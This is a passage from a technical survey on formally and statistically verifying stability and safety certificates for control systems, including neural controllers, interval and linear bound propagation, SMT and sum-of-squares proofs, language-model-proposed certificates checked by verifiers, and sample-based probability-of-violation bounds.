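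They tried this on four systems with two state variables:

| System | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 488 | proved |
| Vehicle with a Stanley path-following controller | 829 | proved |
| Unicycle with a neural path-following controller | 9,825 | proved |
| Inverted pendulum with a neural controller | 78,182 | not proved |

An earlier method used 9 million evenly spaced samples for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system. The new proof used triangles whose longest sides ranged from 0.02 to 0.58, so some parts of the region needed far denser sampling than others.

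The pendulum's candidate was valid, which Hsieh and colleagues confirmed by giving the equations to a solver. The covering argument failed because the neural controller reacts very abruptly, which pushes L to about 10,000, compared with 10 to 100 for the other systems. The program stopped when it needed triangles less than 0.0001 across. A controller can therefore be stable and still be nearly impossible to certify from samples. Training it to respond more smoothly would reduce the computation needed for the proof.

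Larger regions can also be harder to certify. For one two-variable polynomial system, the number of samples rose from 96 on a disc of radius 1 to 116,843 on a disc of radius 5, and at radius 10 the program reached its limit of 500,000 without a proof. The program certified seven of eight polynomial systems with two or three variables at radius 1, and four of the eight at radius 10.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete save samples differently, by using the fact that deep inside the safe set a barrier function B can rise without becoming positive. In their example, they test B(f(x)) ≤ 0.8B(x) − 0.01 at sampled states but need to prove only B(f(x)) ≤ 0.6B(x), which still prevents B from becoming positive. B is negative inside the set, so the second condition is looser by 0.01 + 0.2|B(x)|. This margin is smallest at the edge of the set, where B is zero, and grows towards the interior, so by their formula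 each tested state covers a radius of about 0.003 near the edge and 0.042 in the innermost band.

Their test system has two state variables, a small neural network as B and a learned controller. Sampling the whole set as densely as its edge would take 2,788,210 states. Dividing the set into 32 bands, each with its own sampling density, reduced this to 273,676. For the condition B(f(x)) ≤ 0.2B(x) alone, the bands reduced the total from 2,064,837 to 111,581.

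These counts depend on L_f = 1.43 for the closed loop. For controllers of this kind, they propose estimating L_f from the steepest slope among sampled pairs. They describe this estimate as a lower bound, so it doesn't justify the sample spacing. Their theorem would yield a certificate, but the example's barrier function doesn't count as one until L_f is proven.

### Random test states

Test states often come from random draws instead of a grid. They leave gaps, but with enough of them large gaps become unlikely. Divide the region into M cells so small that any two states in the same cell are within distance d. If each draw lands in any given cell with probability at least q, then N independent draws all miss that cell with probability at most (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). The probability that they miss at least one of the M cells is no more than M·e^(−qN). So

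N ≥ (1/q) ln(M/δ)

draws leave no cell empty with probability at least 1 − δ. Every state then lies within d of a tested one, and the covering argument gives s(x) ≥ m − Ld at every state. This is a high-confidence worst-case bound: it holds with confidence 1 − δ and allows no exceptions within the region.

For the square with d = 0.005, cells of side 0.005 give M = 160,000. Uniform sampling then needs about 2.7 million draws for 99 percent confidence, 66 times as many as the grid. In six dimensions it needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, 2,600 times as many as the grid. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra draws, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. On the square, going from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent raises the number of draws by a little over half.

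The argument works only if the sampling density q is at least some constant ρ > 0 times the uniform density everywhere. It is then enough to draw 1/ρ times as many samples as uniform sampling would need. If q doesn't meet this condition, no number of samples gives this guarantee. Data logged from a working controller usually don't meet it, because the controller avoids many of the states that a worst-case claim has to cover.

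Samari and colleagues compare the two kinds of guarantee. With a valid Lipschitz constant, a grid gives a bound with no confidence level, and independent random samples give a bound at every state with a stated confidence. Without a Lipschitz constant, random samples limit only the fraction of states that violate the inequality, as discussed in "Bounds on the probability of violation". Both stronger guarantees require starting the system from many states, so Samari and colleagues consider them suited mainly to simulators. When the system has only a few state variables, a tester can also measure the largest gap the random samples left, and the covering argument then applies without a confidence level.

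### Small probability, large distance

A bound on the violating fraction can also give a worst-case bound, because if the slack at some state is −v, it stays negative within distance v/L of that state. Suppose at most a millionth of the volume of the cube [−1, 1]⁶ is known to violate the inequality. A ball with that volume has radius 0.15, so with L = 10 the slack at its centre could be as low as −1.5. In the square [−1, 1]², the same fraction allows a radius of only 0.0011 and a slack of −0.011. The radius grows as the n-th root of the fraction, so in high dimensions even a tiny fraction allows a deep violation.

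The shape of the region matters too. At a corner of the six-dimensional cube, only one sixty-fourth of a ball centered there lies inside the cube, so the same volume allows a radius of 0.30 and a slack of −3. Mulagaleti and Del Prete overlook this in their version for random samples. They bound the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the violating set and conclude that every violating state lies at most about that far from a state in the region that passes the test. But if the violating set is a quarter-disc of radius 1 in the corner of a large square, the largest disc that fits inside it has radius 0.41, while the corner is at distance 1 from the nearest state that passes. Their confidence bound therefore needs an extra condition on the shape of the region.

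Liu and colleagues study the same problem for reachable sets, where a reachable set contains every state that a system can occupy at time T after starting in a given set. They draw starting states independently, simulate the closed loop from each one, and estimate the reachable set from the final states. Many existing methods guarantee that such an estimate misses only a small share of the probability mass, which still allows it to miss states far from the rest. For example, if the reachable set is a disc of radius 1 with a spike 1 unit long and 0.001 wide at its base, the spike contains about 0.016 percent of the area. If the final states are uniformly distributed over the set, 1,000 samples miss the spike entirely with probability 0.85. An estimate without the spike contains almost all the probability mass, but the tip is 1 unit outside it. If there is an obstacle at the tip, the system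 will wrongly appear safe.

They therefore measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set. To connect this distance with probability, they assume that the set of starting states has no thin spikes or cusps and that the sampling density has a positive minimum. They also assume that the system's velocity has Lipschitz constant L (here L describes the system's motion, not the slack), so two trajectories that start a distance a apart are at most e^(LT)·a apart at time T.

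The minimum density matters in practice. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues drew starting states from a disc using a uniform density and two densities that fell to zero at the edge. All three could produce any state inside the disc. After a million samples, one estimator's average error was 0.007 with the uniform density, 0.06 with the density that fell more slowly and 0.18 with the one that fell faster.

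### How many samples a reachable set takes

Under these assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the number of samples needed for accuracy r. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states, and let ρ be the minimum density relative to uniform. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reachable state is within r of a sampled end state if

N ≥ (4ⁿ/ρ)(e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ [ln(8ⁿ(e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/δ)].

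The proof applies the cell argument above to small balls that cover the reachable set. This bounds only one direction of the Hausdorff distance, and the other depends on how far the chosen estimate extends beyond the true set.

The lower bound applies to every method of estimating the set from independent samples. If

N < (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1),

and r is not too large, then for each method there is some system on which its error exceeds r with probability greater than δ.

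The proof compares two cases in which the starting states fill an n-dimensional ball of radius R except for a small hole, placed differently in each case. The system expands distances by a factor of e^(LT), so a hole of radius slightly more than 2e^(−LT)r grows to more than 2r, and no estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. A sample distinguishes the two cases only if it lands where the other case has its hole, which happens with probability roughly (2e^(−LT)r/R)ⁿ.

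Both bounds grow like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, apart from a logarithm in the upper one, but their constants differ greatly. With LT = 1, R/r = 100, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 21,000 samples in two dimensions and the upper bound about 22 million. In six dimensions they are about 7 × 10¹² and 8 × 10¹⁹. The result is therefore better evidence of how the number of samples grows than of how many a given system needs.

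The lower bound also describes the worst case among systems with the stated L, and the proof attains it using a system that expands in every direction. A controller that draws trajectories together can be much easier to verify. In the robot-arm experiments of Liu and colleagues, the error grew only slowly with T because the controller limited how far trajectories spread apart.

The theorem covers only independent samples. An adaptive method, which uses earlier results to choose the next starting state, falls outside it, so Liu and colleagues tested one by experiment. Their method moves starting states in directions that push the end states away from those already found. They compared it with uniform sampling on simulated arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. From the rates at which they found the error to fall, halving it multiplies the number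 of samples by about the following factors:

| State variables | Independent samples | Adaptive samples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

With one or three samples, the adaptive method sometimes did slightly worse because it concentrated on a few extreme directions. With 3,000 samples, its error was 31 to 39 percent lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive sampling "improves constants but not the scaling". Their fits are somewhat more favorable, with its error falling at a faster rate for all three arms. But the adaptive method still needed more samples to halve its error as state variables were added. Tests of one adaptive method on three arms cannot establish whether a better method could avoid exponential growth in the number of samples.

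## Proving the inequality over a whole region

The covering argument tests single states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the slack between them. Someone who has the formulas for the model, the controller and the candidate can instead bound the slack directly over a whole set of states. Most verifiers take a box, which is a range for each state variable, and calculate a lower bound on the slack over that box. If the bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. If boxes with positive bounds cover the region, the candidate is a certificate.

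### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to get such a number is to replace every quantity in the calculation with a range. Take the closed loop f(x) = 0.8x − 0.1x³ with V(x) = x², and let x lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1:

- V(x) lies between 0.81 and 1.
- 0.8x lies between 0.72 and 0.8, and 0.1x³ between 0.0729 and 0.1.
- f(x), the difference of these two terms, lies between 0.62 and 0.7271.
- V(f(x)) lies between 0.384 and 0.529.

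The slack V(x) − V(f(x)) is therefore at least 0.81 − 0.529 = 0.281 at every state in the interval.

The true minimum on this interval is 0.391, at x = 0.9. The bound is lower because interval arithmetic ignores that all the terms share the same x. For instance, the upper limit for f(x) combines 0.8x at x = 1 with 0.1x³ at x = 0.9. Ignoring this shared x can only widen the ranges, so the method is sound.

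On the wider interval from 0.5 to 1, the same calculation puts the slack between −0.37 and 0.91, so it doesn't show whether the inequality holds. The true slack there never drops below 0.0998, which means the lower bound is negative only because it is loose.

### Splitting, and the three possible outcomes

Narrower intervals give tighter bounds, so a verifier splits any interval that fails and tries the pieces. This procedure is known as branch and bound. On an interval from a to b, with 0 < a < b ≤ 1, the lower bound on the slack is

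a² − (0.8b − 0.1a³)².

If b is at most 1.25a, then 0.8b is at most a. The quantity in the bracket is then smaller than a, and the bound is positive. An interval can therefore end 1.25 times as far from zero as it starts, so the first runs from 0.01 to 0.0125, the second from 0.0125 to about 0.0156, and so on. The range from 0.01 to 1 spans a factor of 100, and 1.25²¹ is about 108, so 21 intervals cover it. Intervals of equal width would all have to be as narrow as the first, and it would take 396 of them.

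The best cuts are not known in advance, so a verifier often just halves any piece that fails. Starting with the interval from 0 to 1, it needs 28 pieces to cover x from 1/128 to 1, four for each doubling of x.

Each box has three possible results. If the lower bound on the slack is positive, the verifier has proven the inequality there. If the upper bound is negative, it has refuted the candidate, because every state in the box is a counterexample. In the earlier example f(x) = −(x + x³)/2, this happens on the interval from 1.04 to 1.05, where V(x) is at most 1.1025 and V(f(x)) is at least 1.171, so the slack is at most −0.068. Otherwise the result is unknown, and the verifier splits the box or searches it for a counterexample.

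The same three results apply to the candidate as a whole. It is proven when every box is proven, and a single counterexample refutes it. If time or memory runs out before either happens, the result is unknown, which does not refute the candidate. In the worked example, the result for the interval from 0.5 to 1 was still unknown even though V is a valid Lyapunov function.

Splitting takes more computation as state variables are added. Halving every side of a box gives 4 pieces in two dimensions and 64 in six. Verifiers limit the number of pieces by cutting one side at a time and by not splitting a box once its bound is positive, so most of the computation happens where the slack is small.

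### The neighbourhood of the target

In the worked example, no interval that includes zero succeeds. From 0 to b, the lower bound is −0.64b², which is negative however small b is. Starting at 0.001 takes 31 intervals and starting at a millionth takes 62, about ten more for each tenfold step towards zero. A tighter numerical bound would not help, because the slack at zero is exactly zero. Even a perfect lower bound would be zero, and any looseness makes it negative.

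Here algebra can deal with the neighbourhood of zero. The slack factors as

s(x) = x²(0.36 + 0.16x² − 0.01x⁴).

For x between −1 and 1, the bracket is at least 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35, so the slack is at least 0.35x², which is positive at every state except zero. A single interval calculation on the bracket is enough to prove this, whereas no number of interval calculations on the original expression would be.

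Neural networks seldom factor like this, so people usually exclude a small set around the target from the proof. This weakens the claim, because a trajectory might enter the excluded set and settle at a state other than the target, or leave again if the set isn't forward invariant.

Li and colleagues rule out the second possibility by excluding a sublevel set, V ≤ c′, instead of a box. They have to exclude something because their network's lowest value may not lie exactly at the target. They prove that V falls wherever it lies between c′ and a larger value c, and that the velocity points inward wherever the set V ≤ c meets the edge of the region. These conditions make both sublevel sets forward invariant and ensure that every trajectory starting in the larger set reaches the smaller one in finite time. The excluded set made up less than 0.1 percent of the larger set.

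### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation gives tighter results because it keeps track of x. It encloses each quantity between straight lines in x instead of two constants, so terms that rise together can partly cancel. On the interval from 0.5 to 1, where intervals gave −0.37, the steps are as follows:

- The curve x³ bends upward, so it lies above its tangent at 0.75. This gives f(x) ≤ 0.631x + 0.085.
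- The square also bends upward, so f(x)² lies below the straight line that joins its values at the ends of the range of f. This gives f(x)² ≤ 0.696x − 0.184.
- By the tangent at 0.75, x² ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625.

Subtracting the second line from the third gives s(x) ≥ 0.804x − 0.378. The lower bound is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is about 0.023, so this one calculation proves the inequality on the whole interval.

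Neural networks suit this method because their weighted sums are already linear, so only the activation functions need enclosing lines. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN propagates these lines through the network layer by layer and processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics card. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used it in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* to check discrete-time controllers. They configured it to favour cutting boxes at the target, where the slack shrinks to zero.

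They also relaxed the condition the verifier has to prove. At each state in a chosen box, either V must fall and the next state must stay in the box, or V must be at least some level ρ. States where V is at least ρ lie outside the claimed region of attraction, so the verifier need not show that V falls there. The claimed region is the part of the box where V < ρ, even if the box cuts through the sublevel set. Suppose the closed loop multiplies both state variables by 0.9 and V = x₁² + x₂². On the square with corners at (±1, ±1), earlier methods certify only the disc of radius 1. The new condition certifies the whole square, which has 27 percent more area.

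Continuous time is harder for linear bounds because the slack, −∇V(x)·f(x), contains products of varying quantities. If p and q are never below p₀ and q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and so

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right side is linear in p and q, but it can be less than pq by as much as the width of p's range times the width of q's. Halving both ranges cuts this maximum error to a quarter, so splitting works, but a system with many state variables has many products like pq, and the gradient of a network with several layers contains even more.

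### Solvers for formulas over the real numbers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula and searches for values that make it true. To prove the inequality, the user has the solver search for a counterexample, which is a state x in the region with s(x) ≤ 0. If the solver returns "unsat", no such state exists and the inequality holds. If it returns "sat", it also provides the counterexample.

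Some SMT solvers give exact answers but accept only certain kinds of formula, mainly polynomials. dReal also accepts functions such as the cosine, which appear in many physical models, but it works with a numerical tolerance δ and returns either "unsat" or "δ-sat". Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, explain that δ-sat means only that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution, so it neither proves nor refutes the inequality.

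In the worked example, the original query, s(x) ≤ 0, has no solution on the region from 0.01 to 1. With δ = 0.001, the loosened query, s(x) ≤ 0.001, is true for every x in the region up to about 0.05, so dReal may answer δ-sat even though the candidate is valid. The smallest slack in the region is 0.000036, so with δ = 0.00001 the loosened query has no solution either, and dReal must answer unsat. An unsat answer is a proof for any δ, so the tolerance can make dReal miss a proof but never report a false one.

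A tool that counts δ-sat as a success can accept an unproven candidate. Cao, Song and colleagues ran five existing tools on 51 systems, and at least one tool accepted a candidate for 19 of them. The tools applied their own conditions, which could include an excluded neighbourhood or a numerical tolerance. Without these allowances, the candidates for only 11 systems passed. Some of the others got a δ-sat answer and some failed a stricter sum-of-squares check, so they are unproven but not refuted.

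### Sums of squares

If the model and the candidate are polynomials, a proof can cover a whole region without splitting it. Gursoy and Mansard's proofs rely on the fact that a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) describes the standard way to find such a sum. The method writes the polynomial as m(x)ᵀWm(x), where m(x) is a vector of products of powers of the state variables and W is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such W has no negative eigenvalues. Finding W is a convex optimisation problem, which solvers handle efficiently.

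For a claim about a limited region, describe the region by p(x) ≥ 0 and look for sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ such that

s(x) = σ₀(x) + σ₁(x)p(x).

Wherever p(x) ≥ 0, nothing on the right side is negative. In the worked example,

s(x) = (0.02x² + 0.01x⁴)(18 − x²).

Here σ₀ is zero, and σ₁ corresponds to m(x) = (x, x²) and a diagonal matrix W with entries 0.02 and 0.01. This one identity proves, without boxes or an excluded set, that the slack is positive at every nonzero state between −√18 and √18 (about ±4.24). The region can't be any larger, because a system that starts at √18 alternates between √18 and −√18 forever.

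The method doesn't apply directly to networks with common activation functions, because those functions are not polynomials. It also needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. For a polynomial of degree six, m(x) can have 10 entries with two state variables and 455 with twelve. As with boxes, a failed search is inconclusive. Under mild conditions, every polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded region has a form of this kind, but the squares may need a much higher degree than the solver allows. The solver also computes W only approximately, which is a source of error discussed in "What a proof leaves out: model, specification and computed network".

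### Solver times

Li and colleagues extended alpha-beta-CROWN to continuous-time systems and compared it with dReal on their trained controllers:

| System | State variables | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path following, tight steering limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
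| Cart and pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, one set only | 6 | none given | 209,504 s |

On the two-variable systems, alpha-beta-CROWN was roughly 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. But with four state variables, its time rose from about 4 seconds to 21 hours.

For the planar quadrotor, the verifier took 58 hours to prove that V falls wherever it lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. No trajectory can cross this thin shell outward, so a system that starts in the set where V is at most 0.2 stays in that set. This proves that the set is invariant, but not that the quadrotor approaches its target. Li and colleagues have no proof for the full quadrotor, which has twelve state variables.

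Li and colleagues' method is fast partly because of how it chooses the levels c′ and c. Earlier work ran a complete verification for each trial value. Li and colleagues instead adjust the levels during a single run. When the verifier finds a counterexample near one end of the range, it moves that end just far enough to exclude the counterexample. Boxes it has already proven remain proven because the new range lies inside the old one.

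The verification times also reflect the products that appear in the continuous-time condition. Yang and colleagues used a discrete-time condition, which involves no gradient, to prove stability for a planar quadrotor controlled from sensor readings alone. A second network estimates the state from those readings, and the proof treats the estimation errors as additional state variables.

### Larger networks

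More neurons also make a proof harder, even with the same number of state variables. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, address this problem for control barrier functions, which require every state to have a permitted action that keeps the system safe. Their program divides the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It computes linear bounds on each piece and splits the longest edge of any piece where these bounds are inconclusive.

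They proved the conditions on all six of their benchmarks. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The hardest benchmark needed three million pieces and 36 minutes on a modest graphics card.

The method assumes that the action enters the equations of motion linearly and that each component of the action has fixed limits. The best action then lies at those limits, so the program can find it from the signs of a few numbers instead of searching over all actions. The method also needs known dynamics that are smooth enough to enclose between linear bounds.

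### Training on bounds over sets

A training loss of zero usually proves nothing, because the loss covers only sampled states. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute the loss from bounds over whole sets instead. In their version of the barrier conditions, as in that of Edwards and colleagues, B has to fall only where it is zero. The loss has one part for each of the three conditions:

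- the amount by which the lower bound of B over the unsafe set falls short of a small positive margin;
- the amount by which the upper bound of B over the starting set exceeds zero;
- the amount by which the upper bound on the rate of change exceeds a small negative number, added up over pieces that together cover every state where B is zero.

If the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere they are required to, and the network is a certificate without a separate verification step. Training also pushes the network towards functions that are easy to bound, since loose bounds raise the loss. However, each time the program adjusts the weights, it must compute new bounds and a new cover of the states where B is zero.

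The method succeeded on 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, from all ten random starts on each, in average times from 0.5 to 19 seconds. Most of the systems were easy for other tools too. Fossil, a tool that alternates between training and an SMT check, also solved the nine-variable system every time, in 1.6 seconds compared with 1.1 for the new method. The new method's advantage was clearer on a linear system with eight state variables, where it took 1.0 second on average, while Fossil took 47.7 seconds and failed in two of ten runs. But Fossil was much faster on a two-variable system with exponential terms, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for the new method.

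Kranzlmüller and colleagues observe that the network size a system needs depends more on how complicated its dynamics are than on its number of state variables. The perfect record also required suitable settings for each benchmark. Eight of the twelve combinations of network and covering method they tried on the system with exponential terms never solved it.

### Monotone systems

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify systems with thousands of state variables by assuming that the system is monotone. In a monotone system, increasing any state variable or input never decreases any variable of the next state. Traffic on a one-way road can behave this way, because more cars now never mean fewer cars later. The method also requires that increasing any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. A limit on traffic density meets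 this condition, but a requirement to keep a pendulum's angle between two limits does not.

Under these assumptions, checking two corners of a box is enough to verify the whole box. Let B be a barrier function that also never decreases when a state variable increases. At every state in the box, B is at least its value at the lowest corner, and one step later it is at most its value one step after the highest corner. To prove that no state in the box can go from B ≤ δ to B > δ in one step, it is enough to show that if B ≤ δ at the lowest corner, then B ≤ δ one step after the highest corner. This requires only a simulator that can start from chosen states, not a Lipschitz constant or a formula for the dynamics.

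Their largest example, a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, took 13,666 simulator queries and 13 minutes. A traffic model with 1,000 state variables took 151,001 queries and nine minutes. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables, provided the number of boxes doesn't grow with it.

Monotonicity simplifies the problem so much that dimension alone is a poor measure of these results. If the starting set is a box, every trajectory stays below the one that starts at the highest corner and receives the largest disturbance at each step, so the system is safe exactly when that trajectory is. Choosing a controller is also easy if the input has a smallest permitted value, because always using that value is at least as safe as any other choice.

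The proof depends on the assumption that the system is monotone, which simulator queries can refute but not confirm. Alavi and colleagues expect physical knowledge of the system to justify the assumption. They also argue that it loses little generality, since any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the larger system can diverge even when the original converges. Suppose each step rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by a tenth. Every trajectory spirals in to the target, but in the standard embedding the gap between the upper and lower limits on the state grows by a factor of up to 1.27 per step.

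### Functions proposed by language models

A language model can propose a candidate certificate as an explicit formula, which a verifier then checks. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because a sound verifier won't accept an invalid certificate, though checking one wastes time.

Ren and Zhao use this to avoid the hard part of the sum-of-squares method. When a solver must find the barrier function and the multipliers σ together, the problem contains products of unknowns, so it is not convex. If a language model supplies the barrier function, the remaining check is convex. They fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new systems with two to five state variables. It produced a provable barrier function for 61.0 percent of them, compared with 58.7 percent for Fossil and 36.4 percent for a solver that searches for everything at once. Fossil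 did better than the model on systems with two state variables (95.2 percent against 81.6) and worse on systems with five (24.3 against 50.0).

The 39 percent of failures illustrate what "unknown" means, because every test system was generated with a valid barrier function. The generating procedure picks B first and then sets the velocity to −∇B + S∇B, where S is a matrix chosen so that the second term never changes B. B then falls at the rate ‖∇B‖². The training examples came from the same procedure, so the model may do worse on systems that arise in practice.

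Cao, Song and colleagues combine SMT solvers with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. GPT-5.6 proposes a candidate and, where the system needs one, a controller. Their program turns the required conditions into separate statements and usually sends each to the SMT solvers first. If the solvers give no definite answer, the language model writes a proof for Lean to check. The model cannot change the statement it has to prove.

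In one of their examples, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The candidate is 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. The proof must show that the candidate increases wherever the system is on that circle. An SMT solver ran out of time on this condition, which contains a cosine. Lean accepted the model's third attempt, and the argument is short enough to follow by hand. On the circle, the rate of change is

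2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², and their sum is at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. Since |x₁x₂| is at most 0.5, the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. The rate is therefore at least 0.3 at every point of the circle, and the proof uses no boxes, tolerance or excluded set.

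The combined method proved its conditions for 81 of 105 systems, 25 of which have five or more state variables. With only SMT solvers it succeeded on 57, and with only Lean on 60. To compare the two directly, Cao, Song and colleagues ran each on the 81 successful candidates. SMT solvers proved all 41 that involved only polynomials, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean proved 34 of those 40 and took about ten minutes for each. Raising the SMT solvers' time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per statement added only one success.

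These gains depend on an explicit model and a candidate short enough to reason about symbolically. Trained networks with thousands of weights are too large for this, so proofs for them still rely mainly on numerical bounds over many boxes.

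## Bounds on the probability of violation

The covering argument needs a valid Lipschitz constant, and a verifier needs formulas for the model, the controller and the candidate. A tester who has neither can still draw random states and compute the slack at each one. This can show that violating states make up only a small fraction of the region, but it can't rule them out.

### The zero-failure bound

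Fix a candidate, and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn state violates the inequality. With uniform sampling, p is the violating share of the region's volume. N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and if p is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. A tester who claims that p ≤ ε whenever all N states pass will therefore make a false claim with probability at most β, provided that

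(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

The claim then has confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, it takes 13,809 samples.

The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so 13,809 samples are enough in any number of dimensions. The covering argument needed 6.4 × 10¹³ tests in six dimensions for a sampled slack of 0.05 and L = 10. Sampling needs fewer tests only because it bounds the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out.

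The number of samples N is roughly ln(1/β)/ε. Raising the confidence by cutting β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles N, while dividing ε by ten multiplies it by ten. Samari and colleagues point out that ε reaches zero only with infinitely many samples, so this kind of test can never exclude a rare but critical violation.

The draws must be independent. A hundred simulated runs of a thousand steps each contain 100,000 states, but these are not 100,000 independent samples, because neighbouring states in a run resemble each other. The bound also applies only to states drawn in the same way as the test states. If the operating system visits some states up to c times as often as the sampling did, the bound on the violating fraction rises from ε to cε.

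The confidence level applies to the test procedure, not to any particular candidate that passes. Suppose a laboratory tests a thousand candidates, each of which violates the inequality on 0.2 percent of the region. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, each test uses 2,995 samples, and on average about 2.5 candidates pass by chance. If the laboratory publishes only those results, every published claim is false, although each test had 95 percent confidence. Dividing β by the number of candidates corrects for this. With the same ε, testing ten candidates at a total β of 10⁻⁶ requires about 16,100 samples per candidate, compared with 13,809 for a single candidate.

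### When some samples fail

If r of the N samples violate the inequality, the candidate is invalid, but the tester can still bound how much of the region violates it. The upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the value of ε that solves

Σₖ₌₀ʳ C(N, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)^(N−k) = β,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most r violations when the true fraction is ε. If the true fraction were any larger, so few violations would turn up with probability less than β. With r = 0 the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound.

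For 13,809 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, the upper limit on the probability of violation is 0.0010 with no violations, 0.0012 with one and 0.0018 with five. To claim a limit of 0.001 despite one violation, the tester needs about 16,700 samples and must choose that number in advance. If the tester instead keeps sampling until the limit is low enough, the stated confidence no longer holds, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. Retraining the candidate on the violations also requires testing it on fresh states, because the old sample is no longer independent of the candidate.

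### When the same data chose the function

Fresh states are sometimes scarce, for example when each one requires a run on real hardware. One can train and test on the same data instead, but the resulting bound is weaker.

For a finite list of M candidates, the probability that at least one violates the condition on more than a fraction ε of the region and still passes all N samples is at most M(1 − ε)^N. With a million candidates and ε = 0.001, keeping this probability below β = 10⁻⁶ takes only about 27,600 samples, twice as many as for a single candidate. But a network with 5,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^160,000 possible settings, for which the same formula requires 111 million samples. A better bound has to use the fact that training usually depends heavily on only a few of the samples.

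The *scenario approach* does this for convex problems. Suppose the candidate is a weighted sum of fixed functions, V(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x). At any one state, the decrease condition is then a linear inequality in the weights. The method draws N states, imposes the condition at each of them, and solves for the best weights that satisfy all N inequalities. The guarantee follows in three steps:

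- With d unknowns, at most d of the inequalities hold the solution in place. A ball rolling downhill in a walled yard comes to rest against at most two walls, and removing the others would not move it.
- For any particular choice of d samples, the solution they determine does not depend on the other N − d, which act as a fresh test. If that solution violates more than ε of the region, the others all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d).
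- There are C(N, d) ways to choose the d samples, so the total probability of a false claim is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

Samari and colleagues give a sharper version, due to Campi and Garatti, in which it is enough that

Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

A simpler sufficient condition is N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). With d = 50 unknowns, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 128,000 samples, nine times as many as for a function fixed in advance. Guarantees of this form are often called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β and "approximately" to the tolerated fraction ε. Conformal prediction, covered in "Calibrated risk metrics", is related.

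The sampled slack m is the largest number that no tested slack falls below, so it solves a scenario problem with one unknown (d = 1). With 13,809 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, at most 0.1 percent of the region therefore has a slack below m. Bounding how far below m the slack can fall requires a Lipschitz constant.

Training all the weights of a network is not a convex problem, and the number of samples that matter can't be known beforehand. It can be counted afterwards. A *compression set* is a subset of the samples from which the training program would have produced exactly the same function. If it has k members, the argument above applies with k in place of d. Since k becomes known only after training, the tester divides β among the N possible sizes, which gives

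C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) ≤ β/N.

With 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁵, a compression set of 10 gives ε = 0.07 and one of 100 gives 0.31.

*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) presents a training method that keeps the compression set small and records it during training. Each sample is a whole simulated trajectory. The program keeps a working set of trajectories and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss in that set. It adds another trajectory only if that trajectory's loss is at least as large and its gradient points against the current direction. Trajectories that never enter the set don't affect the weights, so training on the set alone would repeat the same updates.

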